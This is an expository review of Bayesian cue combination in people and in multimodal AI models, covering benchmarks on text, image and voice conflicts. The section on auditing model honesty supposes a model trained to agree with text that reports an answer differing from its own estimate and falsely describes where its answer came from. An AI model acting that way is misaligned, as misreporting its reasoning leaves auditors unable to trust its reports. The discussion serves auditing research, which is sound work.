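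Rahnev and Denison's deeper objection is to the word "optimal". To find the best answer, a researcher must specify how noisy the observer's readings are, what the observer expects before seeing anything (the prior), and how bad each kind of error is (the loss). The optimal decision rule minimises the expected loss given those three. If the researcher accepts whatever noise, prior and loss the observer has, almost any behaviour counts as optimal. Someone who closes their eyes and guesses is making the best use of the information they have left. For any noise, loss and decision rule, some prior makes the rule optimal. On the ruler, always answering 0.60 is optimal for an observer who was certain from the start that the marker was there.

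They recommend testing each assumption separately instead of arguing about the label "optimal". For instance, low-contrast objects often seem to move more slowly than they do, and researchers explained this as the optimal result of a prior expectation that things move slowly. Later experiments tested that expectation and found that fast, low-contrast objects can seem to move faster than they do, which the explanation doesn't predict.

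In *Credo for optimality*, one of more than twenty commentaries published with the article, Stocker defends optimality as a productive hypothesis that yields numerical predictions before an experiment begins. He argues that it is too early to call people suboptimal, because researchers have only begun to study the brain's internal limits. He gives the example of perceived orientation, which is often biased away from the orientations people should expect most, although the usual model predicts a bias toward them. When he and a colleague added the constraint that the brain must use limited resources efficiently, the model predicted the observed bias. It also predicted a new relationship between bias and discrimination threshold, which other researchers can use to test the constraint.

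In their reply to Rahnev and Denison, Zhao and Warren take the opposite side and question why anyone should expect people to average conflicting cues. If a landmark and a walker's sense of their own movement indicate different directions, a walker who heads between the two will get lost. People in such conflicts often follow one cue alone.

In their response, Rahnev and Denison note that all the commentators accept that behaviour is "sensible", meaning suited to people's goals and constraints. They reject the stronger claim that optimality alone could predict all behaviour. Stocker defends optimality by changing the assumptions, which is compatible with Rahnev and Denison's point about definitions.

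An experiment on the sense of direction shows how much one assumption can change the result of a test of optimality. In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2014) had seven people judge whether they were moving left or right of straight ahead. The cues were a moving platform, a moving visual scene, or both, and people could answer at any time within two seconds. They did badly by the usual test. With the clearest visual motion, six of the seven had significantly worse thresholds with both cues than with vision alone.

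They also answered much sooner with both cues. Suppose vision supplies 4 units of information per second and the platform supplies 1, for a total of 5. Someone who watches the scene alone for 1.5 seconds collects 6 units, while someone who uses both cues for one second collects 5. The second person is less accurate despite using all the information available in that time. Drugowitsch and colleagues built a model that accumulates evidence from both cues until it reaches a limit, then answers. It reproduced people's choices and reaction times, which suggests that they combined the evidence almost optimally and traded some accuracy for speed. But the researchers fitted parameters of the model to each person's data, so its success is a weaker test than a prediction fixed in advance.

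### Why neither result settles whether a model is honest

When an observer performs below the optimum, the shortfall alone doesn't show why. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) points out that many earlier studies could not distinguish a wrong strategy from a sound strategy carried out imprecisely. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more than two possible answers and used computational models to infer what information reached the decision. They concluded that most of the sensory information was lost before it got there.

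An auditor of a language model faces the same difficulty. Return to the ruler, with the image at 0.50, a range in the sentence centred on 0.60, and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.02. The formula gives the image a weight of 0.2 and predicts an average answer of 0.58. Suppose that the model's answers average 0.595, which implies a weight of only 0.05. At least three explanations fit:

- The model underestimates the image's reliability, treating its standard deviation as 0.087. It outputs its best estimate, but the estimate is a poor one.
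- The errors from the two cues have a correlation of about 0.42. In that case 0.05 is the best possible weight, and the experimenter was wrong to assume independence.
- Training rewarded the model for agreeing with text. Suppose that the cost of an answer is its squared distance from the true position plus three times its squared distance from the sentence's position. The model's best estimate is 0.58, but the answer with the lowest expected cost is (0.58 + 3 × 0.60) / 4, or 0.595.

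The last case is the only one in which the answer differs from the model's own best estimate, so it is the one that should worry an auditor. Yet it produces the same answer as the first case on every trial, with the same scatter, so more trials of the same kind can't separate them. The auditor would have to change what the model gains by agreeing with the sentence, or look for the estimate of 0.58 inside the model. The answer of 0.595 is also optimal for the penalty that training imposed, so a model can be optimal in this sense and still misreport what it has worked out.

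A model that matches the original formula could also mislead. It might answer 0.58 and report that it read this position from the ruler, when four fifths of the answer came from the sentence. The mean and scatter of its answers would pass the test even though its account of where they came from was false.

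## Whether models weight sources by reliability

Most of the models tested give a source more weight when it is clearer, as people do. But they tend to adjust the weight by less than the formula requires, and many of their answers copy one source instead of averaging the two. How far a model falls short also depends on how the experimenter measures reliability, which is harder to define for a model than for a person.

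### BayesBench

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, created the benchmark BayesBench from tasks that perception scientists give to people. (A different benchmark with the same name, from *BayesBench* by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026, tests how models update their beliefs during a conversation.) Ma and colleagues tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript.

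The first three tasks came as text, as an image or as both. In the text version of the marker task, keyboard characters formed the line and a 0 stood for the marker. The text and image always showed the same thing, so there was no deliberate conflict. The researchers used a model's answers to each cue alone to predict how accurate it should be with both if it combined them ideally. Their efficiency measure divides the error of this ideal combination by the model's actual error, so a value below 1 means the model combined the cues badly.

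GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models but had poor efficiency, especially on the path task. Its error on that task was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, on a scale where 1 is the error of always guessing the middle of the range. If we treat these errors as standard deviations, the image should get a weight of 0.01² / (0.01² + 0.2²), or 0.0025. The model should have practically ignored the image, but the image still influenced its answers when it had both cues. Even an image weight of 0.1 would raise the error from 0.01 to 0.022, because the image is so much less reliable than the text.

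Ma and colleagues attribute GPT-5 Mini's near-perfect text score to reasoning, which they turned off in the other models but could only reduce in this one. The text version of the task described the path at length, so a model that reasons can calculate the distance. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would have given GPT-5 Mini a high score despite its poor use of the image.

Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, had a lower error than the ideal combination predicts. The prediction assumes that the model gets the same information from each cue whether or not the other is present. The predicted error could be too high if, for example, the text helped the model to read the image. The researchers suggest that the model combined the cues non-linearly, since a non-linear method predicted its answers better than a weighted average did.

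BayesBench also includes a Bayesian Consistency Score, which tests whether a model relies more on its expectations when the evidence gets worse. The prompts included earlier trials, so a model could learn what values to expect. For each condition, the researchers fitted a weighted average of the current stimulus and a fixed expectation to the model's answers. They then made five changes that should increase the weight on the expectation:

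- blurring every image equally
- blurring the images more and more over the session
- warning the model that the data were noisy
- giving it the range of earlier values
- showing it more of its earlier trials

A change scored +1 if the weight on the expectation rose or stayed the same and −1 if it fell. It scored 0 if the weight passed 0.9, because the model was then almost ignoring the stimulus. Over three tasks, the total could range from −15 to 15.

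GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, 11.9, followed by Llama 4 Maverick with 10.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, 0.7. GPT-5 Mini could score well despite combining cues badly because the score counts the direction of each change, not its size. For the two kinds of blur, the score also uses trials with the image alone, so it can't show whether a model shifts its weight from the image to the text. The researchers examined that shift separately and found that many of the models gave a blurred image less weight on the line-ratio task.

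### The ruler at 36 levels of reliability

The ruler experiment tests this shift more directly, because the two cues conflict and the experimenters varied the reliability of both. Xie and Alanwar used six levels of image quality, from a sharp marker to a broad blob in a noisy picture, and six levels of sentence precision, from an exact position to a range covering half the line. For each of the 36 combinations, they compared the weight a model gave the image with the weight an ideal observer would give it.

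If we plot the observed weights against the ideal ones, the slope of the best-fitting line measures how strongly the model responds to reliability. A slope of 1 means its weight on the image rises as much as the ideal weight does, and a slope of 0 means reliability has no effect on it.

| Model | Slope if the sentence's errors are Gaussian | Slope if the range is literal | Literal range, without the instruction to combine |
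|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

All the slopes are positive, so every model gave the image more weight when the formula gave it a higher weight. Whether any model came close to the ideal depends on how we interpret the sentence. If the image puts the marker at 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the sentence puts it between 0.55 and 0.65, an observer who treats the sentence as a Gaussian estimate centred on 0.60 would answer about 0.51, which is outside the stated range. An observer who takes the range literally would answer about 0.55. The choice of interpretation affects many trials, because the image's position fell outside the stated range on 39% of conflict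 trials. The literal reading seems fairer because the stated range did set firm limits. On that reading, the slopes run from 0.11 to 0.82.

The slopes also depended on the prompt, which originally told the models to combine the two sources. When the researchers removed that instruction, the slopes rose in four of the five models they retested, and Phi-4-multimodal's went from 0.11 to 0.29. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the prompt's wording rather than a fixed limit on what the models can do.

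A slope also doesn't show whether the weights are right on average. The models' mean weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54, so most of the error came from giving the text too much weight. But Qwen3-VL-32B, which had the highest slope on the literal reading, gave a clean image a weight of 0.70 even when the sentence stated the exact position and copying it would have been right every time.

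Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal read the ruler worst and had the lowest slopes. They are the only two of the six models not built on a Qwen language model, so the experiment can't show whether poor vision or the underlying language model explains their low slopes.

### How copying can look like averaging

Depending on the model, 39% to 78% of the answers on the ruler task were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. Copying the sentence is correct when it gives an exact position, but the sentence gave one in only six of the 36 combinations. In many of the others, a weight of 0.3 on the image meant the model had copied the sentence on most trials and read the ruler on the rest.

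Copying of this kind can even produce a perfect slope. When the marker is blurred, a model that never averages could copy the sentence on 90% of trials and read the ruler on the other 10%, so its average weight on the image would be 0.1. When the marker is sharp, it could copy the sentence on 40% of trials and read the ruler on 60%, for an average weight of 0.6. If the ideal weights are also 0.1 and 0.6, its slope is 1, although none of its answers combines the two cues. Tests on people have the same ambiguity between averaging and switching, and a model that switches, like a person who does, gains no precision from the second cue.

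To detect switching, an experimenter has to look at the distribution of answers. Each answer can be expressed as a weight, the fraction of the distance from the sentence's position to the image's. A model that averages the cues with a weight of 0.3 produces a cluster around 0.3, while a model that switches produces one cluster at 0 and another around 1. If the model copies the sentence exactly, the cluster at 0 is easy to find, and the experimenter can examine the other answers separately. If a model copies the sentence 60% of the time and its overall average weight is 0.3, its remaining answers must have an average weight of 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. This suggests that some of those answers are compromises between the cues or inexact copies of the sentence.

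Rounding can hide a small weight on the image and make a model appear to be copying, so it would help to ask for three decimal places. Xie and Alanwar ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable output, so the switching they saw was between different inputs. Sampling many answers to one input at a higher temperature would show whether the model also switches when the input stays the same.

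Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using log-odds, which give a graded result for each question. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four open models an image and a passage that supported different answers to a question. They blurred the image to six levels and replaced anywhere from none to all of the words in the passage. As either source got worse, the models' preferences shifted towards the other.

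Two rules with no fitted parameters predicted each preference from the model's log-odds when it saw one source at a time. One rule followed whichever source made the model more confident, and the other added the evidence from both. Adding the evidence did better for all four models, with an R² of 0.48 to 0.72 against 0.45 to 0.61, although the gain was only about 0.03 in three of them. It also reduced the mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities by 30% to 43%. With a fitted weight for each source, R² rose to between 0.69 and 0.86. Models therefore seem to blend evidence when they choose between two answers, even though they often copy when they have to produce a number.

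### An image against an expectation

An image can also conflict with what the model has learned about the world. In a second experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs to produce, for example, a purple banana or a green stop sign. They drew a box around the object and asked for its colour twice, once using its name, such as "the banana", and once calling it only "the object". Any difference between the answers shows the effect of naming the object.

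The image influenced the models' answers far more than the word did. On clear pictures, the six models gave the colour in the image 64% to 79% of the time, and naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by only 0.04 to 0.09. Using a more specific noun does not by itself explain the drop, because for objects with no usual colour, such as cups and umbrellas, naming the object either made no difference or raised the probability by up to 0.09.

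The researchers then drained the colour from the photographs in steps. If models weight sources by reliability, the object's name should affect their answers more as the colour fades. It did in five of the six models, measured relative to how often each model gave the pictured colour when the question didn't name the object. Naming the object reduced those answers by 6% to 12% on clear pictures and by 10% to 36% at the fourth step.

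Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, found a similar pattern with pictures that contain something unexpected, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured a model's expectation by its preference between the expected answer and the pictured one when it saw no image. Ten of eleven open models were more likely to give the pictured answer when the image was clearer and when the expectation was weaker. Three recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also gave the pictured answer more often when the image was clearer.

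These effects were consistent but small. Clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in the open models' decisions on new pictures. Such small effects may be why studies of the subject seem to disagree. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) measured how uncertain a model was with each source alone, and found that models followed the text steadily less as their uncertainty about it rose relative to the other source. But *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models' preference for text or images changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence, and that no single factor it examined reliably predicted the preference. Both findings can be true if reliability shifts the average while other features of the prompt decide most cases.

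Vankadaru and DuTell also identified an error that could make a model appear to ignore reliability. Many models shrink an image before processing it, which removes much of the added blur. In three models that take small images of a fixed size, the weight on clarity was close to zero (−0.01 to 0.07) when they blurred the full-size picture, but rose to 0.31–0.33 when they shrank the picture before blurring it. The blur also has to affect the relevant part of the picture. Blurring the unexpected object clearly changed the models' preferences, while removing the colour from an equal area elsewhere had almost no effect.

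### Robots with the wrong instruction

Xie and Alanwar's third experiment used models that control a robot arm. These models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated household scenes. In one group, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share the same scene, so the robot needs the instruction to know which one to do. In another, LIBERO-Object, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so a model can learn to recognise the task from the scene. The researchers replaced the instruction with one for a different task that was possible in the same scene.

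The model OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly instructed task on 97% of trials in LIBERO-Goal. In LIBERO-Object, it did so on 0% to 1% of trials and completed the scene's usual task on almost all the rest. It completed the usual task just as often when the instruction was gibberish. The instructions were equally clear in both groups of tasks, so their reliability during testing can't explain the difference. The groups differed in how much information the instruction had added to the scene during training.

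A second model, π0.5, was less extreme. It also followed the new instruction on 97% of trials in LIBERO-Goal, but in LIBERO-Object it completed the instructed task on 28%, the usual task on 30% and neither on 42%. So training on redundant instructions doesn't always lead a model to discard them, but the instruction had lost much of its influence in both models. π0.5 completed neither task on many trials, which shows why giving a cue partial weight can be worse than ignoring it when the cues call for different actions.

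Xie and Alanwar tried to test this explanation by adding a coloured square to the corner of every LIBERO-Goal training image, with a different colour for each task. Although the square alone was enough to identify the task, the trained model followed the instruction on 92% of trials when the two conflicted, compared with 93% for a model that had never seen the squares. They suggest that the model could already follow instructions before this training and so did not need to learn a second cue. Their explanation for the LIBERO-Object result is plausible, but it still rests on a comparison between groups of tasks that differ in other ways.

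### What reliability means for a model that repeats itself

Calculating ideal weights requires measuring each cue's reliability. A person's errors vary between stimuli and between repetitions of the same stimulus, but a model's errors at temperature 0 vary only between stimuli.

Vision scientists separate error caused by the stimuli from error that arises inside the observer by showing people exactly the same series of stimuli twice. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* explains that the total variance is the sum of these two parts, and that the correlation between the two runs gives the stimuli's share. For a model at temperature 0, the correlation is 1. Its error can still vary from item to item, but the stimuli cause all of that variance. A discrimination threshold reflects the total variance, so the closest equivalent for such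 a model is its error across many different items.

Xie and Alanwar used the mean squared error, which counts constant bias as well as variance. Ma and colleagues calculated two ideal combinations of the cues. One used the variance of the model's answers to each cue, without using the true values. By that measure, a model that answered 0.50 to every image would seem perfectly reliable, because its variance would be zero. The other corrected each cue's answers for constant bias and for stretching or compression of the scale, then used the remaining errors, including any correlation between the cues.

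These choices can produce very different ideal weights. Suppose a model reads every marker 0.03 too far to the right, with a scatter of 0.01 around that offset, and reads the sentence without bias but with a scatter of 0.02. The first two rows of the table follow from these figures. The other two rows use invented but possible values for the same model.

| Measure of uncertainty | Image | Sentence | Ideal weight on the image |
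|---|---|---|---|
| Error across positions, including bias | 0.032 | 0.020 | 0.29 |
| Error across positions, after correcting the bias | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.80 |
| Spread of repeated answers to one input | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty that the model states | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.20 |

If this model gave the image a weight of 0.29, an experimenter could conclude that the weight was ideal, too low or too high.

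Error across positions shows which weights would make the answers most accurate, but the model may have no information about how large its errors are. The spread of its answers and its stated uncertainty are closer to what it could use when it answers, if they are accurate.

Models often understate their uncertainty. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) asked models for ranges that should contain the true value a given percentage of the time, and found that the ranges contained it less often than that. The problem persists in recent models. In the data-analysis tasks of *CausalDS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals contained the true value only 46% of the time. If a model understates its uncertainty by the same factor for both cues, the ideal weights don't change, because the factor cancels. But if it states half the correct standard deviation for the image and the correct one for the other cue,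 the image's ideal weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

Another possible measure is the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer, but this depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models and calculated their probabilities in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers also changed. A correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt. An experimenter who measures reliability this way should keep the prompts for single cues as close as possible to the prompt that contains both cues.

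Measuring how much a model's answers vary when a question is repeated normally requires many samples, but *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that a probe can predict this spread from the model's hidden states. The probe's 95% intervals contained about 95% of the answers the model then produced. The probe therefore predicts the model's own variation well, but this result doesn't show how close the answers are to the truth.

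Experimenters also can't assume that models share the features of human perception. People's estimates of a quantity generally become noisier as the quantity grows. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) looked for this pattern in three language models by placing 26 numbers in five different sentences and measuring how much the hidden states for each number varied. They varied slightly less for larger numbers.

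Researchers can check a reliability measure by trying it on a case where the right result is known. Xie and Alanwar had planned to compare their models with an ideal observer in the colour experiment too. They estimated the strength of the image from the question that didn't name the object, and the strength of the expectation from a question such as "What color is a banana?" They tested the method on objects with no usual colour, where the expectation should make no difference. Its predictions were wrong by as much as 0.32 in probability, so they abandoned the comparison and reported only the difference between the two questions.

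## Capture, when one source decides the answer

On many trials of the ruler task, models copied the sentence exactly and the image had no effect. Perception researchers use the term capture for cases where one cue almost wholly determines the answer even though another is available. Capture can happen because that cue provides much stronger evidence, or because the observer gives it more weight than the evidence justifies. Only the second is a bias, and the two can't be distinguished from the answer alone.

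In *Vision and Touch*, Rock and Victor (1964) had people hold an object while looking at it through a distorting lens. When people then drew the object or picked a match for it, their answers followed what they had seen, and they often did not notice a conflict. Hershberger and Misceo (1996), in *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size*, describe the version that tested size. People looked at a 25 mm plastic square through the lens while gripping it through a silk cloth that hid their hand. After five seconds, they felt a set of hidden squares and chose the one that matched. Their choices averaged 16.2 mm. The lens made the square look smaller, and people who only looked at it judged it to be 15.8 mm wide. If touch alone would have given 25 mm, vision had a weight of (25 − 16.2) / (25 − 15.8), or 0.96.

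### A changed percept or a changed response

Rock and Victor concluded that the square felt as small as it looked. Hershberger and Misceo point out that people may instead have ignored how it felt, remembered how large it looked, and searched by touch for a square of that size. Vision would then have changed their response but not their percept, the size they felt. Both explanations predict a match of about 16 mm, so this result doesn't show which is correct.

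Researchers can separate them by making people attend to touch and asking for the size in more than one way. In 1966, Klein had people look at one peg while feeling a thinner one that seemed to be the same object, then match its width by touch four times. Klein also measured matches after sight alone and touch alone, and used them to calculate the weight of vision in the combined condition, which averaged 0.14 among 18-year-olds. In 1972, McDonnell and Duffett let ten people examine a block for two minutes before telling them whether to match its length by sight or by touch. When matching by touch, nine of the ten chose a length closer to the one they had felt than to the one they had seen.

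These experiments used two objects presented as one, so people may not have treated the cues as belonging together. Hershberger and Misceo therefore went back to a single square, seen through a lens that made it look smaller, and tested 72 students. Vision dominated when the students matched by sight, and touch dominated when they matched by touch, whether or not they knew in advance which match they would make. If vision had changed how the square felt, the matches by touch would have followed the seen size too. For size, at least, much of the apparent capture depended on how the experimenter asked for the answer.

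### Why vision usually wins

Reliability-weighted integration predicts capture whenever one cue is far more precise than the other. If touch has five times the standard deviation of vision, the formula gives vision a weight of 25/26, or 0.96. At ten times, the weight is 0.99. An observer who averages the cues perfectly would then seem to ignore touch.

The same account predicts that capture will reverse when the dominant cue gets worse. Barua and colleagues recount that in 1983 Morton Heller blurred people's vision and found that touch then dominated their judgments of shape. Alais and Burr likewise reversed the ventriloquist effect by blurring the lights. Hearing can also capture vision without blur when people judge timing, which hearing resolves more finely. Burr and Alais describe a steady light, seen out of the corner of the eye, that appears to pulse when paired with a pulsing sound.

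Reliability may not explain all of Rock and Victor's result. A weight of 0.96 requires touch to be nearly five times as noisy as vision, but in Ernst and Banks's experiment touch was only about twice as noisy when the image was clear. That ratio predicts a weight of about 0.8 and a match of 17.6 mm instead of 16.2 mm. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different equipment and Rock and Victor's conflict was much larger.

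Experiments that measured reliability directly give better evidence for an added bias. Burr and Alais note that Battaglia and colleagues also combined sights and sounds, in 2003, and found that vision dominated more than the formula predicted. Battaglia's group kept the Bayesian framework and added a bias towards vision. Meijer and colleagues later found extra weight on vision in a larger study.

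### Text over images, and images over text

Research on models has followed a similar course, beginning with reports that one source dominates. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten vision-language models 5,500 questions about images, each with a passage that was correct, wrong or irrelevant. They warned the models that the passage might contain errors. They kept the questions for which a model gave one answer from the image alone and another from the passage alone. They then counted how often the model, given both, chose the passage's answer over the image's.

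When the passage was wrong, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed it in 86% of these cases on a set of everyday photographs. It followed correct passages equally often, which is why Deng and colleagues called the behaviour "blind faith in text". Its accuracy on the photographs fell from 79% without a passage to 29% with a wrong one. But on the same questions, GPT-4o followed the wrong passage in only 27% of cases and Claude Sonnet in 10%, and Claude Sonnet's accuracy didn't fall.

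Some influences on this preference were unrelated to the quality of the evidence. One model, Phi3.5, followed the text more when the passage came before the image. The preference also reflected the evidence, in that models tended to follow whichever source they were confident about when they were unsure about the other. When they were unsure about both, they often gave a third answer. Telling a model which source to focus on had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 16.8% of cases when told to focus on it and 14.2% when told to focus on the image.

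Like Rock and Victor's observers, models may miss the conflict. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (Wu, Kale and Raghunathan, 2025) measured how often models reported that their sources disagreed. The rate was as high as 90% when both sources were of the same type, and as low as 3% when one was text and the other an image. Poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because models reported conflicts between two images about as often as between two texts. Asking them to report any conflict helped, but a gap remained.

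A general preference for text can't explain all the results. Barua and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2026) on models that lean towards vision, and Hua and colleagues (2025) on preferences that vary with a model's architecture. In Xie and Alanwar's recoloured photographs, too, the pictured colour had far more influence than the object's name.

### Words over voices

A speech recording carries two cues, what the speaker says and how the speaker sounds. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, put these cues in conflict in their VoxParadox benchmark. Its 2,000 multiple-choice questions ask about ten properties of a recording, such as the speaker's age, the emotion in the voice or the number of people speaking. The speaker always says something false about the property in question. An elderly-sounding speaker might say "I am a child". Across 12 models, 64%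 of answers matched the words and 15% matched the voice. For GPT-4o Audio, the figures were 82% and 9%.

The researchers then played the recordings backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties such as pitch and volume. Audio Flamingo 3 had matched the voice on 17% of the original questions, and now matched it on 39%. The words had therefore been suppressing an ability to use the voice, though a modest one. Six of the seven models tested this way scored between 34% and 44%, compared with about 27% for guessing. Reversal may also remove some vocal cues, but these scores suggest that the voice gave the models much weaker evidence than the words did.

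Retraining results support the same conclusion. Extra training on questions about voices and other sounds raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on VoxParadox from 17% to 35%. When Pang and colleagues also gave its language model access to earlier layers of the audio component, similar training raised accuracy to 60%. The difference suggests that the original connection passed on too little vocal information, although probes showed that the model also left much of what it received unused.

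*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) found that models performed at chance when they had to detect pain in a voice reading neutral sentences, and examples of the task didn't help. They did very well when the speaker described the pain in words. If the voice and the words conflicted about pain, a model like this would follow the words because it gets almost no usable evidence from the voice.

A voice system can identify a sound and still fail to act on it, so weak hearing doesn't explain every case. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems on simulated calls in which the words stayed the same but a sound changed the correct action. When the sound meant the caller needed protection, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time. In one call, a customer agrees to have the power disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. All four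 leading systems identified the monitor when asked, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold that utility rules require.

Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise those four systems' scores by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions about what they heard would raise them by 0.28. Some of the poor decisions may reflect uncertainty about what to do. On calls where emotion was the cue, the four systems clearly outperformed a transcript-only pipeline when the instructions stated the relevant rule, but had no detectable advantage without one. Mangla chose these analyses after seeing the data, so their results are less certain than the overall error rates.

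### A formula that separates evidence from weight

To find out why a source wins, researchers need to measure how much evidence it supplies and how much weight the model gives that evidence. Barua and colleagues measured both in an experiment with blurred images and garbled passages. They used 2,765 examples in 36 combinations of blur and text noise. In one example, the question is what colour the sky is. The image shows a clear blue sky, the passage describes it as overcast and grey, and neither answer counts as correct.

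Their formula starts from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two answers. For the sky, it gives

log-odds of grey = log [P(passage, image | grey) / P(passage, image | blue)] + prior.

The first term compares the probability of this passage and image if the sky were grey with their probability if it were blue. The prior is the model's log-odds when it sees only the question.

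Suppose that the passage and the image are independent once we know the sky's true colour. Then the probability of seeing both is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

log-odds of grey = text evidence + image evidence + prior.

The experimenter can't observe either kind of evidence directly, but the same rule applies when the model sees only one source. With the passage alone, the log-odds are the text evidence plus the prior, so subtracting the prior gives the text evidence. The same method gives the image evidence, which is usually negative because the image supports blue. The experimenter can therefore predict the answer to both sources together by asking the question with the passage alone, with the image alone, and with neither.

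This prediction assumes that each source has as much effect in combination as it has alone. Barua and colleagues relaxed that assumption by giving each source a weight:

log-odds of grey = a × text evidence + b × image evidence + prior.

Unlike the cue weights in the ruler example, these weights don't have to sum to one and don't depend on reliability. Blurring an image reduces the image evidence but doesn't change b. The ratio a/b measures integration bias. The model favours text when the ratio is above one and images when it is below one.

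The researchers fitted a and b separately for each model and each of three sets of images: scanned documents, everyday photographs and real-world scenes such as streets. They fitted them using only the 11 conditions in which at least one source was intact, then predicted the model's preferences on new examples in the other 25, where both sources were degraded. The table gives the average R² for the weighted formula and, model by model, for the two simpler rules described earlier, winner-take-all (the more convincing source alone) and the unweighted sum.

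| Model | Winner-take-all | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The weighted formula also reduced the mismatch between predicted and observed probabilities by 39% to 63% compared with the unweighted sum. This second measure is useful because R² can make a weak fit look good. Results were similar for three larger models from the same families, with an R² of 0.76 to 0.87.

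Barua and colleagues also tested the formula's assumption that the effect of the passage doesn't depend on what the image shows. Adding an interaction between the two barely improved the predictions, raising R² by at most 0.001. In another test, they degraded the sources in new ways, by blacking out pixels and rewriting the passages to be vaguer. The old weights predicted the new results almost as well as freshly fitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower. The weights therefore seem fairly stable for a given model and type of image.

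### Following the text while favouring the image

The fitted weights show that a model can give images more weight than text and still follow the text. The next table gives the average strength of each kind of evidence when both sources were intact, and the weight each model gave it. Each range covers the three sets of images.

| Model | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Text weight ÷ image weight |
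|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.4 to 2.7 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.4 to 2.9 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.4 to 3.8 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.9 to 3.1 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

Take Qwen3.5-4B on the real-world scenes. The text evidence averaged 4.77, the image evidence −1.65 and the prior −0.10. The fitted weights were 0.48 for text and 0.71 for images, so the predicted log-odds are

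0.48 × 4.77 − 0.71 × 1.65 − 0.10 = 1.0.

That corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for the text's answer. The model weighted the image about one and a half times as heavily as the text, but the text supplied almost three times as much evidence. On scanned documents, the same model also weighted the image more heavily, but the text evidence was only 1.4 times as strong as the image evidence. The predicted log-odds there are close to zero, and the model's actual answers leaned slightly towards the image. An experimenter who looked only at the answers might conclude that the model gives more weight to text in one setting and to images in the other.

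The design of the examples gave the text an advantage, because a passage states its answer outright, whereas a model has to interpret an image. The models preferred the intended answer on 92% to 96% of examples when they saw only an intact passage, but on 69% to 91% when they saw only an intact image.

This helps explain "blind faith in text", since the passages for the documents and photographs came from Deng and colleagues' own benchmark. Barua and colleagues argue that the earlier result came largely from stronger text evidence. This is plausible, but they didn't test the ten models in the earlier study, some of which may also have been biased toward text. Qwen2.5-VL-3B clearly had such a bias on everyday photographs, where it gave text 1.45 times the weight of images.

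Noise in the measured evidence can also make a fitted weight too low. If the image-only answers were noisier than the text-only answers, the fit would understate the weight on images. Barua and colleagues repeated the fit on averages over many examples, which removes much of this noise. The bias towards images in Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash remained, but some of the smaller biases in the other two models changed size or direction.

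Even a stable integration bias need not be a mistake, because the formula measures evidence by the model's own confidence, which may be too high. On everyday photographs, the average text evidence for Qwen3.5-4B was 6.13, or odds of about 460 to 1. Few captions are that reliable, so giving the text a weight below one could make the combined answer more accurate. The measure of preference is also approximate. It comes from the probabilities of two fixed answers, and when the models reasoned freely before choosing, their consistent choices agreed with it 75% to 82% of the time.

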